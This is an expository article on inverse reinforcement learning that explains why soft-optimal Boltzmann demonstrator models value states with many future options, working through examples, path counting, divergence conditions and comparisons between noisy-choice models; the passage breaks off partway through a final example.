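# Why soft-optimal Boltzmann models favor states with many future options

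## Demonstrations, rewards and the Boltzmann model

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. A program takes a record of how a person or agent, called the demonstrator, behaved and searches for a reward function that explains it. A reward function gives a number to each thing the demonstrator might do, and it explains the recorded behaviour if that behaviour makes sense as an attempt to collect a high total. Engineers use these methods when a goal is easier to show than to write down. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give walking and driving as examples, and note that even pushing a peg into a hole with only a camera for guidance needs a non-trivial reward function.

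People make mistakes, so a method that infers rewards from their demonstrations needs a model of how they make them. The usual choice is the Boltzmann model, in which the demonstrator picks better actions more often than worse ones but picks every action sometimes. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls it the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. In the version most common in reward inference, a state gains value merely by having more good courses of action available from it. A demonstrator who fits this version will tend to move towards states with many options, even when none of those options is better than the single option available elsewhere.

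### A walk to the shop

A person at a door wants to get to a shop, either along a corridor or across a square. It takes one minute to reach the middle of the corridor or the edge of the square, and one more to reach the shop. The corridor has one way through, while the square has three equally long ways across (left of a fountain, right of it, or under an arcade). The person therefore has four routes, and each takes two minutes.

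Reinforcement learning describes such a situation as a Markov decision process. The states are the places where the person can be (door, corridor, square and shop). The actions are the moves available in each state, with two at the door, one in the corridor and three in the square. Taking action a in state s gives a reward r(s, a), which here is −1 for each minute of walking. The walk ends at the shop. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Discounting matters little over a two-minute walk, so γ = 1 here. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

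Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, counting both the immediate reward and the value of the state that follows. The value of a state can be defined in two ways, and whether the model favors states with many future options depends entirely on which definition the modeller picks.

### Why the inference needs noise

Suppose an observer has a record of ten walks, nine through the corridor and one across the square, but does not know the person's rewards. The person may dislike rain or crowds, for example.

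If the demonstrator always takes the best action, the nine walks imply that the corridor is at least as good as the square, and the tenth implies the reverse. Only an exact tie satisfies both, which is an odd conclusion to draw from a nine-to-one split. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the general form, in which each choice by a perfectly rational demonstrator becomes a constraint that the chosen option earns at least as much reward as every alternative. These constraints rule out too much when the demonstrator makes a mistake and too little otherwise. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) takes this degeneracy as part of its starting point.

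Economists found the same problem in real data. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, who maintained the buses in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided when to replace each engine. In the simplest model, the optimal policy is to replace an engine as soon as its mileage passes a fixed threshold. Zurcher replaced engines at mileages from 82,400 to 387,300. No single threshold fits that range, whatever the model's parameters, and Rust concluded more generally that real data never exactly obey a deterministic decision rule.

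A noise model gets round this by giving every possible course of action some probability. Inference then becomes ordinary statistics. The likelihood of a reward function r is the probability that a demonstrator with that reward would have produced the record:

L(r) = P(walk 1 | r) × P(walk 2 | r) × … × P(walk 10 | r)

The observer picks the r that maximizes L or, in the Bayesian version, multiplies L by a prior and keeps a distribution over rewards. A reward of zero everywhere is no longer guaranteed to fit the demonstrations, because it describes someone with no reason to favour the corridor, who would be unlikely to take it nine times out of ten.

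Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes in the open air or number of turns. Ziebart and colleagues showed that the slope of the log-likelihood is then the difference between the average feature values in the demonstrations and their expected values under the model. The fit stops improving when the two are equal. If the demonstrator's walks include an average of a tenth of a minute in the square, so do walks under the fitted model.

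### The Boltzmann rule

The Boltzmann rule says how the probabilities depend on the Q-values:

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)), with the sum over all actions a′ available in s

The parameter β, called the inverse temperature after the term from physics, measures how strongly the demonstrator favours better actions. At β = 0, all actions are equally probable. As β tends to infinity, the probability concentrates on the best action, or splits evenly among the best actions if several tie, and the model recovers the constraints of the noiseless case.

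The odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their Q-values, multiplied by β. If a demonstrator takes the corridor nine times for every time they take the square, we estimate that β × (Q of corridor − Q of square) = log 9, or about 2.2. This estimate can't separate β from the size of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the behaviour unchanged. Pitis concludes that the "right" temperature has no meaning until someone fixes the reward scale. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) follows the common convention of setting the temperature to 1 and reading rewards in those units.

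The figure of 2.2 also describes Q-values, but the observer wanted rewards. To infer rewards from Q-values, the observer needs a theory of how the demonstrator accounts for the future.

### Two Bellman equations

A Bellman equation defines a state's value in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. In the two versions that matter here, s′ is the next state and E is the average over an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

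| | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of an action | Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] | Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] |
| Value of a state | V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) | V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a)), summed over a |

The two sides differ only in the second row, where a log-sum-exp replaces the maximum. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) note in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* that restoring the maximum turns their algorithm into value iteration, the textbook method for finding an optimal policy.

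The hard value of a state is its value if the best action is always taken from there on. The soft value is the logarithm of the sum of the actions' exponentiated Q-values. When one action is far better than the rest, its term dominates the sum and the two values nearly agree. When a state has only one action, the soft value is that action's Q-value, so any difference from the hard value comes from later states. When several actions are about equally good, the sum has several large terms and the soft value is higher than the best action's Q-value.

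For the walker, the corridor has one onward action worth −1, so its hard and soft values are both −1. The square has three onward actions worth −1 each, so its hard value is −1 and its soft value is −1 + (log 3)/β. If the walker applies the Boltzmann rule at the door with hard values, both routes are worth −2 and the walker takes each half the time. With soft values, the odds are three to one in favour of the square. A soft-optimal demonstrator chooses in this second way, with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q itself contains soft values.

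The two equations give different Q-values only because they value future states differently. When γ = 0, V(s′) drops out and Q is the immediate reward in both equations. The Boltzmann model then reduces to the multinomial logit, a one-shot choice model long familiar in economics.

### Everything the demonstrator could have done

The same odds come out of a different starting point, which has no Bellman equation in it. Ziebart and colleagues, in the 2008 paper, assigned probabilities to whole routes. With β written in, their rule for a world without chance is

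P(route) = exp(β × total reward of the route) / Z

where Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(β × total reward) over every route the demonstrator could have taken. Routes with equal rewards get equal probabilities. The walker has four routes with a total of −2, so Z = 4 exp(−2β), each route has probability 1/4, and three of the four cross the square.

Under the soft equations, the probability of an action is exp(β[Q(s, a) − V(s)]). The two results agree because V(square) cancels when these probabilities are multiplied along a route across the square: it is added for the leg that ends there and subtracted for the leg that starts there. The product is the exponential of β times the route's total reward, divided by exp(βV(door)). That divisor must be Z, so the soft value of the door is (1/β) log Z. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people pick routes,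 uses this cancellation to connect inverse reinforcement learning with the recursive logit, a model that transport researchers use for journeys through street networks.

The soft value of a state therefore sums over everything the demonstrator might do from there, and the modeller has to decide what "everything" includes. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as an implicit choice from the set of all trajectories the person could have shown, and they warn that the observer never sees this set and may get it wrong. In the first large application, published in 2008, Ziebart and colleagues modelled the roads around Pittsburgh, with over 300,000 road segments as states, and learned from about 100,000 miles of taxi driving. Such a network has too many routes to list. A backward recursion computes the sum without listing them, but Ziebart and colleagues still replaced the class of all routes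 below a fixed length with a smaller class of "reasonably good paths", partly for speed and partly to limit driving in circles. This was a sensible engineering choice, but it changed Z by changing which routes were included in the sum.

### Where the model comes from

In 1959, the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that each option has a positive number and that people choose an option with probability equal to its number divided by the total for all options. Setting that number to exp(βQ) gives the Boltzmann rule. According to *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, Luce based his own argument for the rule on his choice axiom. The axiom's best-known consequence is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available.

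In 1987, Rust extended the rule to decisions with future consequences. In his model, Zurcher makes no mistakes, but he sees things that the statistician does not, such as a driver's report that a bus is running smoothly or a shop with no free service bay. The model represents these as a random bonus or penalty for each action, which Zurcher knows before he picks the best one. If these shocks follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, the expected value of the best action is exactly a log-sum-exp. Economists call this the inclusive value of a set of choices, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains.

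Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, introduced in 2008, derived the formula from statistics. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and the method picks the most spread-out distribution over routes that matches the features of the demonstrations. But the entropy of a distribution over whole routes includes randomness that comes from the world, and Gleave and Toyer show that maximising it biases the model towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. The causal form, introduced in 2010, corrects this by counting only the randomness in the demonstrator's own choices. The walk to the shop involves no chance, so the two forms coincide there.

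Rust's superintendent sees the shocks and chooses the best action, while the demonstrator in the entropy model spreads out their choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that the two models have the same Q-values and policy once the scale and average of the shocks are suitably fixed, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the entropy term in the demonstrator's model equals the average shock for the chosen action in Rust's model.

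Both models send the walker across the square three-quarters of the time. Raising β to make the walker more careful doesn't change this, because β cancels when all four routes have the same reward. Why should a noisy chooser prefer the square when both ways are equally good?

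## How log-sum-exp rewards a state for its options

A soft-optimal walker prefers the square because the square's soft value adds up three exponentials and the corridor's has only one. When all the actions in a state are equally good, the sum is easy to work out. For n actions worth q each,

V = (1/β) log(n × exp(βq)) = q + (log n)/β

The demonstrator receives q whichever action they take. The second term depends only on the number of actions and the inverse temperature. At β = 1, having two equal options instead of one adds 0.69 to the value of a state, having four adds 1.39, and having a hundred adds 4.61. Each doubling adds another 0.69, so the total has no upper limit, though the hundredth option adds only about 0.01. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015) point out in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion* that such a chooser prefers a menu of many roughly similar objects to a menu with just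 one of them.

Their example is a student leaving school. Starting work leads to one particular job, while college leads to a choice between two jobs. Suppose all three jobs are equally good and college is just as pleasant as working in the meantime. A soft-optimal student then goes to college with probability 2^γ / (1 + 2^γ), where γ is the discount factor and β cancels, as it did with the walker. Without discounting, this probability is two-thirds. At γ = 0.5 it is 59%, and at γ = 0 it is a half, because the student no longer cares about the future, where the extra option lies.

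### The average value chosen, plus entropy

Options usually differ in value. Taking logarithms of the soft choice probabilities, π(a) = exp(β[Q(a) − V]), gives

V = Q(a) − (1/β) log π(a)

This holds for every action, good or bad. A poor action has a low Q(a), but it also has a low probability, and the two terms balance exactly. Since the equation holds for each action, it also holds for their average, weighted by how often the demonstrator takes them:

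V = Σ π(a)Q(a) + H(π)/β, where H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

H(π) is the entropy of the choice. It is zero for a demonstrator who always picks the same action, and reaches its maximum of log n for one who picks evenly among n actions. The soft value is the average value of the actions chosen plus the entropy divided by β. Pitis calls this second term the option premium.

The premium starts from the average action, not the best one. A noisy demonstrator loses something by sometimes choosing badly, and the premium always makes up at least that loss. To see this, compare the sum of exponentials with its largest term. The sum can't be smaller than that term, and it can't be larger than n times that term, so

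max Q ≤ V ≤ max Q + (log n)/β

The soft value reaches the upper bound when all n actions tie, and raising β squeezes the two bounds together.

### Only viable options count

The number of actions in a state is a poor guide to its premium unless the actions are about equally good. In each menu below, the best option is worth 0 and β = 1.

| Menu | Average value chosen | Option premium | Soft value |
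|---|---|---|---|
| One option worth 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four options worth 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| One worth 0, three worth −3 | −0.39 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| One worth 0, twenty worth −3 | −1.50 | 2.19 | 0.69 |

Four good options raise the soft value by 1.39, while one good option and three poor ones raise it by only 0.14. In the second case, the demonstrator takes the good option 87% of the time and each poor one about 4% of the time, and most of the premium only offsets the value lost by choosing poor options.

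The probabilities also give the value of a single option. Removing an action that the demonstrator chooses with probability π takes away a fraction π of the sum of exponentials and leaves 1 − π of it. The soft value therefore falls by

−(1/β) log(1 − π)

At β = 1, removing an action taken 1% of the time lowers the state's soft value by 0.01, removing one taken half the time lowers it by 0.69, and removing one taken 90% of the time lowers it by 2.30. The other actions affect this loss only through π, the probability of taking the removed action. An observer who knew β and trusted the model could therefore calculate an option's worth from how often the demonstrator takes it. Pitis gives a similar result for small changes: raising an action's Q-value slightly raises the soft value of the state by π times as much. Such a change raises the hard value only if it is to the best action.

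Removing an option never raises a state's soft value. Even a very bad option, such as a door that leads off a cliff, adds a small amount to it.

### When poor options outweigh a good one

In the last row of the table, twenty options worth −3 contribute about as much to the sum as one more option worth 0 would, because exp(3) is about 20. A state with enough mediocre options can therefore have a higher soft value than a state whose best action is much better.

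*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example in which an agent first chooses between two states. In the first, a narrow range of actions earns 1 and every other action loses 20. In the second, every action loses 1. An agent that could choose precisely would pick the first state and collect 1.

The actions in this example are numbers between −1 and 1, so an integral replaces the sum, and the width of a range of actions replaces the number of options. The winning range has width 0.2, and the range of actions that lose 1 has width 2. At β = 1, ignoring a discount factor of 0.99, the soft value of the state with the winning actions is 1 + log 0.2, or about −0.61. The soft value of the state where the agent always loses is −1 + log 2, or about −0.31. The losing state has the higher value because its tenfold greater width adds log 10, or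 about 2.3, while its reward is only 2 lower. The winning state has the higher value once β exceeds about 1.15.

Zhang and colleagues then trained two learning algorithms on the problem. Soft actor-critic, which maximizes reward plus entropy, converged on the actions that lead to the losing state. Proximal policy optimization, their comparison without maximum entropy, found the right actions. They also trained both algorithms to fly a simulated quadrotor along a path. Soft actor-critic learned well with simplified physics but failed with realistic physics, where fewer actions keep the aircraft under control. Proximal policy optimization still succeeded with realistic physics.

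The flight result is harder to interpret than the small example because the two algorithms differ in more than one respect. In the small example, the exact soft values already produce the misleading ranking, so it doesn't depend on how well an algorithm learns. One could object that a thousand ways of losing the same amount shouldn't count as a thousand options, which is the problem of duplicate options.

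### Three readings of the formula

At least three accounts of a demonstrator's behavior lead to the algebra that produces the option premium, but they explain quite differently why the square is attractive.

**The best of several draws.** In Rust's model of the bus superintendent, each action comes with a random shock that the demonstrator sees before choosing. Suppose that every action is worth q plus an independent Gumbel shock with an average of zero. The probability that one shock is below x is

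exp(−exp(−βx − 0.577))

where 0.577 is Euler's constant, which puts the average at zero. The best of n shocks is below x only if all of them are, and the probability of that is the same expression raised to the power n. Raising it to that power multiplies the inner exponential by n, which has the same effect as replacing x with x − (log n)/β. So the best of n shocks has the same distribution as a single shock, moved up by exactly (log n)/β.

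In this story, the walker benefits from having more routes across the square. On a given day the arcade may be dry or the left side of the fountain may be empty, so a walker with three ways across gets the best of three draws, compared with one draw in the corridor. Fudenberg and Strzalecki describe every added item as another chance of a good shock with no downside, since the chooser can ignore it if the shock is bad. They note that any model with random payoffs behaves this way unless the shocks to some items are perfectly correlated. The Gumbel distribution only gives the benefit its logarithmic form. *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025) uses this property of the Gumbel distribution at every junction of a road network to turn the maximum over onward roads into a log-sum-exp.

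**A bonus for randomizing.** The shocks can be left out altogether. Suppose instead that the demonstrator values unpredictability and chooses a distribution p over actions to maximize

Σ p(a)Q(a) + H(p)/β

The Boltzmann distribution is the unique solution, and the maximum is the soft value. The walker now prefers the square because they can spread their choice over three actions there without losing reward, while the corridor forces them to be predictable.

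This bonus affects where the demonstrator goes as well as what they do on arrival. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that the expected total includes the entropy term, so the policy seeks out states that combine high entropy with high return. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) contrasts this with an earlier method that maximized entropy only at the current step. An agent trained by the earlier method would vary its route across the square once it got there, but it would not go to the square for the entropy available there.

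*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) removes the reward and keeps only the bonus, so its agent maximizes the discounted entropy of its future path. Given two rooms that differ only in the number of available actions, the agent prefers the room with more. It avoids that room if many of the places in it are traps with no way out, because an agent in a trap has only one action from then on and gains no further entropy. In a simulated arena with four rooms and a food source in each, the agent could move only while it had energy. It roamed through all four rooms, but when its energy ran low it went almost straight to food. It sought food only because food kept its options open, though an observer could easily conclude that it liked food.

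Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also show that a small change to the bonus removes the agent's preference for states with many actions, though the agent still randomizes. The change is to measure entropy relative to an even choice among the available actions, which amounts to subtracting log n in a state with n actions.

**A weighted count of paths.** The third reading takes the soft value as (1/β) log Z, where Z is the partition function over whole paths. It assumes neither shocks nor a preference for randomness. If all rewards are zero, Z is the number of paths. With nonzero rewards, a path can count for more or less than one.

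The algorithm of Ziebart and colleagues computes the count backwards from the possible final states, each of which has a count of 1. To find the count of a state one step earlier, it multiplies the next state's count by the exponential of the reward collected on the way, for each action, and adds up the results. The probability of an action is its share of this total. For the walk to the shop at β = 1, the corridor gets a count of exp(−1) and the square gets a count three times as large.

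Under this reading, the square has a premium because more routes cross it, and the walker gains nothing from being there. The premium is the same size under all of these readings, but whether it reflects a real preference depends on which one is true of the demonstrator.

### The premium grows with the horizon

In a one-step choice among n actions, the premium is at most (log n)/β. It can be much larger in longer problems, because Q-values include the soft values of later states, which include their own premiums.

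Take a region where every state has b actions, all of them earn the same reward r, and all of them lead to another state in the region. The soft value is the same everywhere, so

V = r + (log b)/β + γV

V = r/(1 − γ) + (log b)/(β(1 − γ))

The first part is the hard value, and the second is the accumulated premium. With β = 1 and γ = 0.99, the premium is about 139 with four actions per state and about 69 with two. A soft-optimal demonstrator would therefore give up a one-off reward of up to about 69 to move from a region with two actions per state to one with four, even if every state in both regions earned the same reward. If a typical step earns about 1, this is a very strong incentive. At β = 10, the same move would be worth about 7.

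Judging the premium from one step can be misleading because the premium accumulates over the planning horizon. A per-step advantage of 0.69, which looks like a modest correction for noise, adds up to about 69 for a demonstrator who plans a hundred steps ahead.

Pitis shows that the same expression bounds the loss in actual reward. If no state has more than b actions, a soft-optimal agent collects at most (log b)/(β(1 − γ)) less actual reward than a perfect one. The actual reward also never falls as β rises. The bound is small when β is high and the horizon is short, but in the example above it guarantees only that the agent loses no more than 139.

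### Counting paths in a grid and a corridor

Without discounting, the premium never stops accumulating, so its total over an endless horizon isn't a useful number. Its rate of growth is.

Suppose a walker moves between neighbouring cells. If every cell had four neighbours, there would be 4^n paths of n steps from a given cell. Real spaces have edges, where the walker has fewer moves. In a corridor of three cells, the walker has two moves from the middle and one from either end. It alternates between the middle and an end, so the number of paths doubles every second step, an average factor of √2 (about 1.41) per step.

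The number of n-step paths generally grows roughly as λ^n, where the growth rate λ is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for every pair of neighbouring cells and a 0 for every other pair. *The various facets of random walk entropy* (Burda, Duda and colleagues, 2010) gives the growth rate for a line of N cells as 2cos(π/(N + 1)), so a corridor of 10 cells has λ = 2cos(π/11) ≈ 1.92. The growth rate for a square grid is the sum of the rates for its two directions, so a 10×10 grid has λ = 4cos(π/11) ≈ 3.84.

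If rewards are equal everywhere, each further step adds about (log λ)/β to the soft value, which is 1.34/β in the grid and 0.65/β in the corridor. The difference is exactly (log 2)/β per step because the grid's growth rate λ is twice the corridor's. Over ten steps, the grid has roughly a thousand times as many paths, up to a factor that depends on the starting cell.

### Where a walker with no goal ends up

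When rewards are equal everywhere and the horizon is very distant, a soft-optimal demonstrator gives about the same probability to all paths of the same length from a given starting point. Physicists have studied this behaviour as the maximal entropy random walk. Burda, Duda and colleagues defined it in *Localization of maximal entropy random walk* (2008) as a random walk in which all paths of a given length between two given points are equally likely. They compared it with the ordinary random walk, in which the walker picks evenly among neighbouring cells at each step.

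The rule for their walk uses the eigenvector ψ that belongs to λ. Its entry ψ(i) is proportional to the number of long paths that start at cell i, so log ψ(i) plays the part of the soft value, up to a constant and the factor β. The probability of moving from i to a neighbour j is

P(i → j) = ψ(j) / (λψ(i))

Multiplying these probabilities along a path cancels every ψ except those of the two ends, so the path's probability doesn't depend on which cells lie in between. In the long run, the walker spends a share ψ(i)² of their time in cell i, whereas the ordinary walker's share is proportional to the cell's number of neighbours.

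The two walks are identical if every cell has the same number of neighbours. To study the effect of a few missing connections, Burda and colleagues took a 40×40 grid, joined opposite edges so that every cell had four neighbours, and removed between 0.1% and 10% of the links at random. Each cell beside a missing link then had three neighbours. The ordinary walker still visits such a cell three-quarters as often as an intact one. But as more links go missing, the maximal-entropy walker spends nearly all its time in a single, roughly circular region with no missing links.

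This happens because ψ counts long paths. A walker near the edge of an intact region will soon reach damaged cells, where each visit reduces the number of possible continuations. A walker deep inside a large intact region can have four moves at every step for a long time. Losing one option in four at scattered cells makes little difference at any one step, but the loss compounds over thousands of steps. Burda and colleagues use an argument from the physics of particles in disordered materials to conclude that the walker settles in the largest defect-free region for any fraction of missing links, however small, if the grid is large enough.

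In the 2010 review, Burda and colleagues drew the intact regions by hand. When they left four circles of different sizes intact on a damaged background, the walker settled in the largest. When they drew four different shapes of equal area, the walker settled in the circle, whose interior is farthest from its edge. They also studied ladders, which are two parallel rows of cells joined by rungs. Removing a single rung from a closed ladder makes the walker most likely to be at the point farthest from the gap, so a missing option affects behaviour far from where it is missing.

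Burda and colleagues describe how a walker who starts somewhere random lingers in a moderately large intact region before moving on to a larger one. They attribute the delay to "entropy barriers", since no difference in energy or reward causes it.

These calculations are exact, but they describe an extreme case with no rewards and no end to the walk. Someone who wants to reach a shop in two minutes has no time to settle anywhere. Still, the calculations show how strongly the premium alone can affect where someone walks. This walker's movements look like those of someone who greatly prefers one neighbourhood, even though no neighbourhood is more rewarding than another.

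### When the sum diverges

Step penalties control this wandering only if they are high enough. Suppose a hall has 10×10 cells and an exit next to one corner. Each step carries a penalty of c, the walk ends at the exit, and there is no discounting. A perfect walker takes a shortest path of at most 19 steps.

The soft value includes every other way to the exit as well, including those that go round in circles first. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) notes that a network with loops generally has infinitely many paths between two points, because a traveller can go round a loop any number of times. A path of n steps has weight exp(−βcn), and the number of such paths grows roughly as λ^n. Together they have a weight that grows or shrinks as

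(λ × exp(−βc))^n

The sum over all lengths is finite only if λ × exp(−βc) is less than 1, which means

c > (log λ)/β

In this hall at β = 1, the threshold is about 1.34. Suppose a step costs 1. Each extra step cuts a path's weight to 37% of what it was but multiplies the number of paths by 3.84, so the combined weight of all paths of a given length rises by about 41% with each step added. Longer and longer paths dominate the sum, so Z is infinite and the soft equations have no finite solution. This happens even though every reward is negative and the hard value of the worst starting cell is only −19.

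For a given cost, the condition sets a minimum for β. With c = 1, the walker's β must be above 1.34. Just above the minimum, the sum is finite, but very long paths still have much of the weight, so the model predicts a lot of wandering.

Ziebart and colleagues noted in 2008 that the partition function always converges if the horizon is finite or the rewards are discounted, but that otherwise it can diverge even when every state's reward is negative. They also argued that this can't affect the final answer, because if all the demonstrations reach their destination in a finite number of steps, the reward weights that fit them best must make the partition function finite.

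The search for those weights is another matter. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) explains that one can't compute the values in a network with loops by working backwards from the destination, because no ordering puts every place before the places that follow it. One has to solve for all of them at once. Oyama (2022), in *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models*, writes the problem in terms of z = exp(βV), which turns the soft Bellman equation into a set of linear equations:

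z = Mz + b

M has an entry exp(β × reward) for each link, and b marks the destination. A solution exists if the spectral radius of M, the largest magnitude among its eigenvalues, is less than 1. When every link has reward −c, this condition gives the same threshold as before. A program that fits the model tries many reward weights, and some can violate the condition even if the initial guess and the true weights both satisfy it.

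Discounting usually removes the difficulty by capping the accumulated premium at (log b)/(β(1 − γ)). But Oyama doubts that travellers on ordinary road networks discount heavily, and most route-choice models do not discount at all. Pitis found an exception in problems where some actions make the future matter more, as a compounding investment might. In his example, a safe action earns 10 and multiplies the value of the future by 0.5, while a risky one loses 25 and multiplies it by 2. A perfect agent always takes the safe action, for a total value of 20. A soft-optimal agent gives the risky action some probability, and below β ≈ 0.38 the soft equation has no finite solution.

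Transport researchers had mostly avoided the problem by allowing only features that travellers dislike, such as time and distance, and by adding a large fixed penalty for U-turns. Oyama points out that even these measures are not guaranteed to work. Excluding features that travellers like also prevents researchers from finding out what people like about a route. These features can cause the problem because a pleasant street raises the weight of every path along it, including those that go up and down it repeatedly.

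Oyama caps the number of steps in a path, which makes the sum finite for any rewards. With data on pedestrians in a city centre, the capped model estimated a positive effect of street greenery on route choice, where the standard model had numerical problems. It also fitted the data and predicted routes better, which Oyama attributes to the cap excluding large detours and repeated loops. This suggests that the standard sum gave weight to continuations that the pedestrians did not consider. *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis* (2025) takes a related approach, removing infeasible routes from the set to address both unstable estimates and unrealistic path probabilities.

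## Which noisy demonstrators value options and which do not

Noisy choice alone doesn't produce the option premium. Two demonstrators can follow the Boltzmann rule with the same β and behave identically in every one-off choice, yet disagree about whether the square is worth more than the corridor. Their behavior differs only when today's choice determines tomorrow's menu, because they then have to value a menu before choosing from it. Fudenberg and Strzalecki build their theory on the fact that models of random choice can make the same predictions about one-off choices but different predictions about sequences of choices.

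### Four values for the same menu

Suppose a state offers n options worth Q(a) each. Four kinds of demonstrator would all choose among them with probability proportional to exp(βQ(a)), but they value the state differently:

- A soft-optimal demonstrator uses V = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(a)).
- A hard-value demonstrator uses V = max Q(a).
- A noise-aware demonstrator uses V = Σ π(a)Q(a), the average worth of the options they will actually choose.
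- A choice-averse demonstrator uses V = (1/β)[log Σ exp(βQ(a)) − κ log n], where κ measures how strongly they dislike large menus.

Each demonstrator then works backwards, using their own V to value earlier actions. The table gives the values of three small menus at β = 1.

| Demonstrator | {0} | {0, 0} | {0, −2} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal | 0 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Hard-value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise-aware | 0 | 0 | −0.24 |
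| Choice-averse, κ = 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.57 |

Only the soft-optimal demonstrator gains from a second option that is as good as the first.

The last column separates all four demonstrators. Faced with {0, −2}, each takes the better option 88% of the time and gets −0.24 on average. The noise-aware demonstrator values the menu at this average. The soft-optimal demonstrator adds the entropy of the choice, which is 0.37. The choice-averse demonstrator subtracts 0.33, which is how far the entropy falls short of its maximum of log 2. The hard-value demonstrator ignores the chance of a mistake. They would choose this menu over {0} 53% (soft-optimal), 50% (hard-value), 44% (noise-aware) and 36% (choice-averse) of the time.

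These differences can change which action a demonstrator takes most often. Suppose each way across the square takes two minutes instead of one, while the corridor still takes one. At β = 1, the soft value of the square is −2 + log 3, or about −0.90, slightly higher than the corridor's −1. The soft-optimal walker therefore takes the square 52% of the time, even though it is slower. The other three walkers value the square at −2 and take it 27% of the time.

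### Planning as if the mistakes will stop

The hard-value model comes from *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), which makes the probability of an observed action proportional to exp(αQ*(s, a)). Here Q* is the value of taking that action and acting optimally afterward, and α corresponds to β.

Taken literally, this describes someone who makes mistakes today but plans as if they will make none from tomorrow on. Offered a choice between the menu {0, −2} and a sure −0.1, they lean towards the menu, although they will average only −0.24 from it because they still make mistakes at the usual rate when they get there.

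Ramachandran and Amir offered the formula more as a way of weighing evidence from competent but imperfect agents than as a psychological theory. They describe α as the observer's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well, and they justify the exponential form by saying it fits their assumptions and is easy to reason with. In their experiments, one demonstrator was a learning program that they stopped a little short of the optimal policy, and the other maximized its reward over a limited number of future steps.

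Papers use the name "Boltzmann-rational" for different models, so a reader has to check the Bellman equation to find out whether a "Boltzmann" demonstrator values options. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the name for the hard-value model and list maximum causal entropy, the soft-optimal model, separately. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, use it for the noise-aware model, which they call the most popular stochastic model in reward inference. Gleave and Toyer call maximum causal entropy the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning.

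The distinction matters when inferring rewards from behaviour. Skalse and Abate consider an observer with unlimited data who uses the hard-value model. They prove that the inferred reward has the right optimal policies as long as the demonstrator gives every action some probability and takes the optimal actions most often. A soft-optimal demonstrator can fail the second condition, as the walker does when the square is slower. If the reward must rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best ones, each model tolerates an error in its own temperature but no other error in the model of behaviour, so neither can safely replace the other. This standard is demanding because even a slight departure from the exact ranking counts as a failure.

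### Expecting one's own mistakes

Chan and colleagues studied how human biases affect reward inference by writing each bias as a change to the Bellman equation. For random error, they replaced the maximum with the Boltzmann operator, which averages the Q-values using the demonstrator's choice probabilities. The resulting V is the reward the demonstrator can expect given how they will behave.

This demonstrator never values a menu above its best option, so they have no option premium. Adding an option scales down the probabilities of all the others by the same factor, so the new average is a mixture of the old average and the new option's value. They therefore welcome a new option if it is worth more than their current average.

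A noise-aware demonstrator can still care about the number of good options, because extra good options make mistakes less likely. Adding a second option worth 0 to {0, −2} lowers the demonstrator's chance of taking the bad option from 12% to 6% and raises the value of the menu from −0.24 to −0.13. A noise-aware walker beside a canal will therefore prefer a wide path to a narrow one if more of the steps available on the wide path keep them dry. To an observer, this looks much like a taste for options, but it disappears when there is nothing bad to avoid. The soft-optimal demonstrator gains 0.63 from the same addition, and would gain 0.69 if there were no bad option.

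For a noise-aware demonstrator, adding a very bad option can do less harm than adding a moderately bad one. At β = 1, adding an option worth −2 to {0} lowers expected value by 0.24, but adding one worth −10 lowers it by less than 0.001. The Boltzmann rule is exponential, so once an option is bad enough, making it worse reduces its probability faster than it increases the harm. This may not hold for people, whose hands can slip even when a mistake would be very harmful.

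There is also a technical problem with this model. The demonstrator's values depend on how they expect to behave, and how they behave depends on their values, so a single reward function can have more than one consistent solution. Suppose that at every step the demonstrator can stay, earn 0.2 and face the same choice again, or quit and earn nothing more. With γ = 0.98, staying forever is worth 10. At β = 1, the following two demonstrators both satisfy the noise-aware equations:

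- One expects to keep staying. Staying is then worth about 10, so they quit only about once in 20,000 choices, as they expected.
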